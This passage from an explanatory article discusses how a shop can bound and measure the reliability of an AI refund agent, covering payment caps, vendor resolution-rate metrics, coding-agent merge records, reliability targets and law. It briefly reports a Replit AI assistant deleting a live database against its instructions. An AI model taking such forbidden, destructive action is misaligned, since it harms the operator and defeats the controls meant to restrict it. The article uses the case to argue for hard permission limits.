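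This argument works because it doesn't depend on the agent's failure rate. The cap applies to every request, so the operational profile doesn't matter, and the cap still applies after the supplier replaces the model. The shop only has to trust a short conventional program, which an engineer can read, test at its boundaries or even prove correct.

The cap also lets the shop use the test results to estimate its losses. At the upper limit of eight serious errors a month, wrong payments would cost it at most $1,600 a month on average.

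A payment cap works only if the agent cannot change it and has no other way to make a payment. A rule in the prompt ensures neither. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. Withholding permission to delete the database would have prevented the deletion.

Some harm is also reversible. If the shop holds each refund for a day, staff can cancel a wrong one, but they can't take back a home address the agent has shown to a stranger. Ghanem lists five criteria for deciding how much an AI system may do alone: consequence, reversibility, urgency, ease of verification, and exposure to attackers.

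Testing is a poor way to support a claim that an agent rarely discloses one customer's data to another. If none of the 4,000 test requests led to a disclosure, the upper limit on the disclosure rate, after the same corrections, would be 0.12%, or about one disclosure a month, which is too high for a shop to want to advertise. The shop can make a much stronger claim, based on the access controls, if the agent's tools can open only the records of the customer who has signed in.

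Restricting what the agent handles can also remove the hardest tasks. If the shop sends all gift-card orders to staff, the agent still handles 98% of all requests, and the upper limit on its failure rate for those requests falls from 0.80% to 0.53%. The shop should confirm the 0.53% figure with new tests, because dropping the worst class after seeing the results makes the agent look slightly more reliable on the rest than it is.

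However, a cap on payments does nothing for customers with valid claims. An agent that refuses every refund never exceeds the cap.

### What vendors report

Salesforce, Fin and Zendesk sell customer service agents and publish performance figures for them. The usual figure is a *resolution rate*, the share of conversations that the agent finishes without human help.

Salesforce reports that its Agentforce product has handled 4.3 million inquiries on the company's own help site and resolved 70% of them. With so many inquiries, random variation in the 70% is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the lack of a confidence limit hardly matters. It matters more that Salesforce does not say in the announcement how many of the resolved inquiries got a correct answer. CX Today's *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard* adds that the company gave no time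 period or independent audit, and advises buyers to ask how often customers come back with the same problem. Salesforce could estimate the share of correct answers by reviewing a random 3,000 of the roughly three million resolved inquiries, which would take about 100 hours at two minutes each.

Fin, which was called Intercom until May 2026, defines its terms more fully. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* says a conversation is resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after the agent's last answer without asking for more help. A frustrated customer who leaves without asking for more help therefore counts as a resolution, and Fin charges $0.99 for it. Fin cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation. A user's post on the company's forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), points out that this misses people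 who phone or email instead.

This definition would make the refund agent look more reliable than it is. It would count overpayments, and wrong refusals that the customer doesn't contest, as resolutions, although under the shop's claim both are serious errors.

Resolution rates also depend on which conversations the vendor counts. In mid-2026, Fin stopped counting those its agent had no chance to answer, for instance because the company using it had told it to pass that topic to staff. In Fin's example, the agent resolves 250 conversations both before and after the change, but its resolution rate rises from 33% to 50%. The new rate is a reasonable measure of how the agent performs when it gets to answer, but comparing it with another vendor's rate, or with Fin's from last year, could easily mislead a buyer. Fin also reports two different average rates across its customers, 76% on one page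 and 67% on another.

Zendesk made a similar change in May. *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) distinguishes *verified* resolutions, where additional signals confirm that the outcome was satisfactory, from *contained* ones, where the agent handled the request without human involvement. The headline rate used to count only verified resolutions and now counts both. If an agent has 400 verified and 200 contained resolutions in 1,000 conversations, the change raises its headline rate from 40% to 60%. Zendesk argues elsewhere that a conversation that simply ends is not a resolution. It still charges only for verified resolutions and reports the two types separately, so a buyer can still calculate the stricter rate.

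Claims about accuracy tend to be vaguer. Intercom's *Fin is the industry-leading AI Agent for customer service* displays "99.9%" above a caption about a low hallucination rate. Presumably this means 99.9% of answers contain nothing invented, but the page gives no definition, test or sample size. Salesforce reports "74% accuracy in responses" for an internal agent without explaining how accuracy was measured.

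Fin's strongest commitment is a guarantee to pay $1 million to a customer with more than 250,000 conversations a month if the resolution rate stays below 65%. At $0.99 per resolution, a customer of that size with a 65% rate would pay Fin about $161,000 a month, so the guarantee is worth around six months of fees. This gives Fin a financial reason to reach 65%, but the guarantee doesn't cover whether the answers are correct.

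A high resolution rate isn't always desirable. VentureBeat reports that Salesforce first celebrated passing only 1% of conversations to people, then raised the share to 5% because customers got better results.

An *availability* promise covers only how much of the time a service is up. A service with 99.9% availability may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. An agent could meet that promise while deciding every refund wrongly, so the shop also needs to know how often the agent's decisions are wrong. It still needs the availability figure, because the agent can't issue refunds while it is down.

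### What field records measure

The best public record of a deployed agent's work concerns Devin, Cognition's coding agent. Devin proposes changes to software as *pull requests*, which the project's owners can choose to merge. Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents in public GitHub repositories, counted 83,590 of Devin's pull requests between late August and mid-October 2026, of which 58,822 (70.4%) were merged. This record has a known denominator, which most published incidents lack.

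However, a merge decision is a weak indicator of whether a change is correct. Only 13.1% of the merged requests had a recorded review, though some owners may have read the code without using GitHub's review feature. A merged change can contain a fault, and owners may reject a correct change because they no longer need it. Counting the merged changes that owners later reversed or repaired would come closer to measuring a failure rate.

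Merge rates can also change quickly. In the previous eight weeks, Amplifying had found a rate of 60.3%. If the requests were independent, random variation would account for less than half a point in either figure. They aren't independent, because each person in a recent sample had opened about ten, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of ten points. Devin, its users or their projects had probably changed. G2, a software review site, lists Cognition's own figure as about 67%, up from about 34%. A buyer can't tell how much of that increase came from a better agent and how much from users learning which tasks to give it.

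Research on deployed agents has mostly covered how companies build and supervise them. In a 2025 study, Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams. They found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and that 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. These findings suggest that many companies already limit their agents' work because they can't measure its reliability well, but the study doesn't give a failure rate for any of the agents.

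### How reliable an agent needs to be

Rabanser and colleagues want an agent working alone in a high-stakes job to succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time (three to five nines). They consider even a 1% failure rate too high there if nobody can predict which tasks will fail. They expect each further nine to be about as hard to gain as the last. For tools whose output a person reviews, such as coding assistants, they accept a lower standard.

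They don't derive the range from costs, but a simple calculation shows where such numbers could come from. Suppose an agent saves S on each task compared with a person, a failure costs L, and people fail at a rate p_h. The agent is then worth using, on average, if:

p < p_h + S / L

If the refund agent saves $4 per request and a serious error costs $60, it can fail up to 6.7 percentage points more often than staff do and still save money. An upper limit of 0.80% on its failure rate is easily good enough. An agent that saves $100 per task but can cause $1 million of damage can fail only 0.01 percentage points more often than a person. If people almost never fail at that job, the agent must succeed about 99.99% of the time.

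The formula doesn't account for who bears the losses. The shop keeps the $4, but a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses bears part of the $60, so the shop should set a stricter limit for wrong refusals than its own profits would justify. Averages are also a poor guide when one failure could ruin the company, which is another reason to cap the damage.

Human review lowers the standard the agent itself has to meet. If staff catch 80% of the agent's errors, a failure rate of 0.5% becomes 0.1%, which is three nines for the whole process. But the shop has to measure the catch rate, which may fall as errors become rarer and reviewers get used to approving everything. Reviewing every request uses up much of the $4 saving. The shop could instead review only large refunds and gift-card orders, where errors cost more or happen more often.

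A business the size of the shop cannot run enough tests to support a claim of 99.999% reliability, so a company that needs that much protection must get most of it from design limits.

### Law and standards

In the United States, a company that advertises an accuracy figure needs evidence for it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to National Law Review, Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but it scored 53% on general text in independent tests. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been developed to classify only academic writing. In effect, the company had made a claim about an operational profile that the product wasn't built for.

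The final order bars Workado from making claims about how well such tools work unless it has competent and reliable evidence, which it must also keep. CyberScoop reports that Workado needs this evidence each time it repeats a claim. The order binds only Workado, whose product is not an agent. But if an agent vendor applied the same rule after changing its model, it would have to show that an earlier figure still held before advertising it again.

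The FTC has since narrowed its approach. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the agency set aside an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool people could use to produce fake reviews, but continued to pursue false claims about what AI products can do. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which wrong outputs are not necessarily unlawful in themselves, but a company may deceive customers if it misrepresents how likely they are. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts the proposal with a 2023 warning from the US consumer finance regulator, which stressed the harm unreliable chatbots can do to people who rely on them. If the FTC adopts the statement, a vendor that publishes an honest failure rate will be safer than one that implies its agent doesn't make mistakes.

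Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and maintain it throughout their life, but it sets no numerical threshold. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy levels and how the provider measured them. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these requirements were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. An agent that decides who gets a loan would be high-risk under the Act, but a refund agent probably wouldn't be.

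Engineers who build protection systems for factories and power plants work to IEC 61508, an international standard with four *safety integrity levels*. For a system that acts only on demand, the least strict level requires a dangerous failure probability below 10%, and each further level divides that limit by ten, reaching 0.01% at level 4. (Rabanser and colleagues give 0.001% for level 4, which is the lower end of that level's range.) Three nines correspond to the limit for level 3 and four nines to the limit for level 4. For software, however, the standard relies mainly on prescribed development methods, most of which assume a program that engineers can specify and inspect.

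ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 international technical report on using AI in safety-related systems, sorts AI technologies by whether engineers can apply existing safety standards to them. It also describes how a conventional component can supervise an AI component and take over when necessary. The refund shop's payment cap is a simple version of this kind of supervision.
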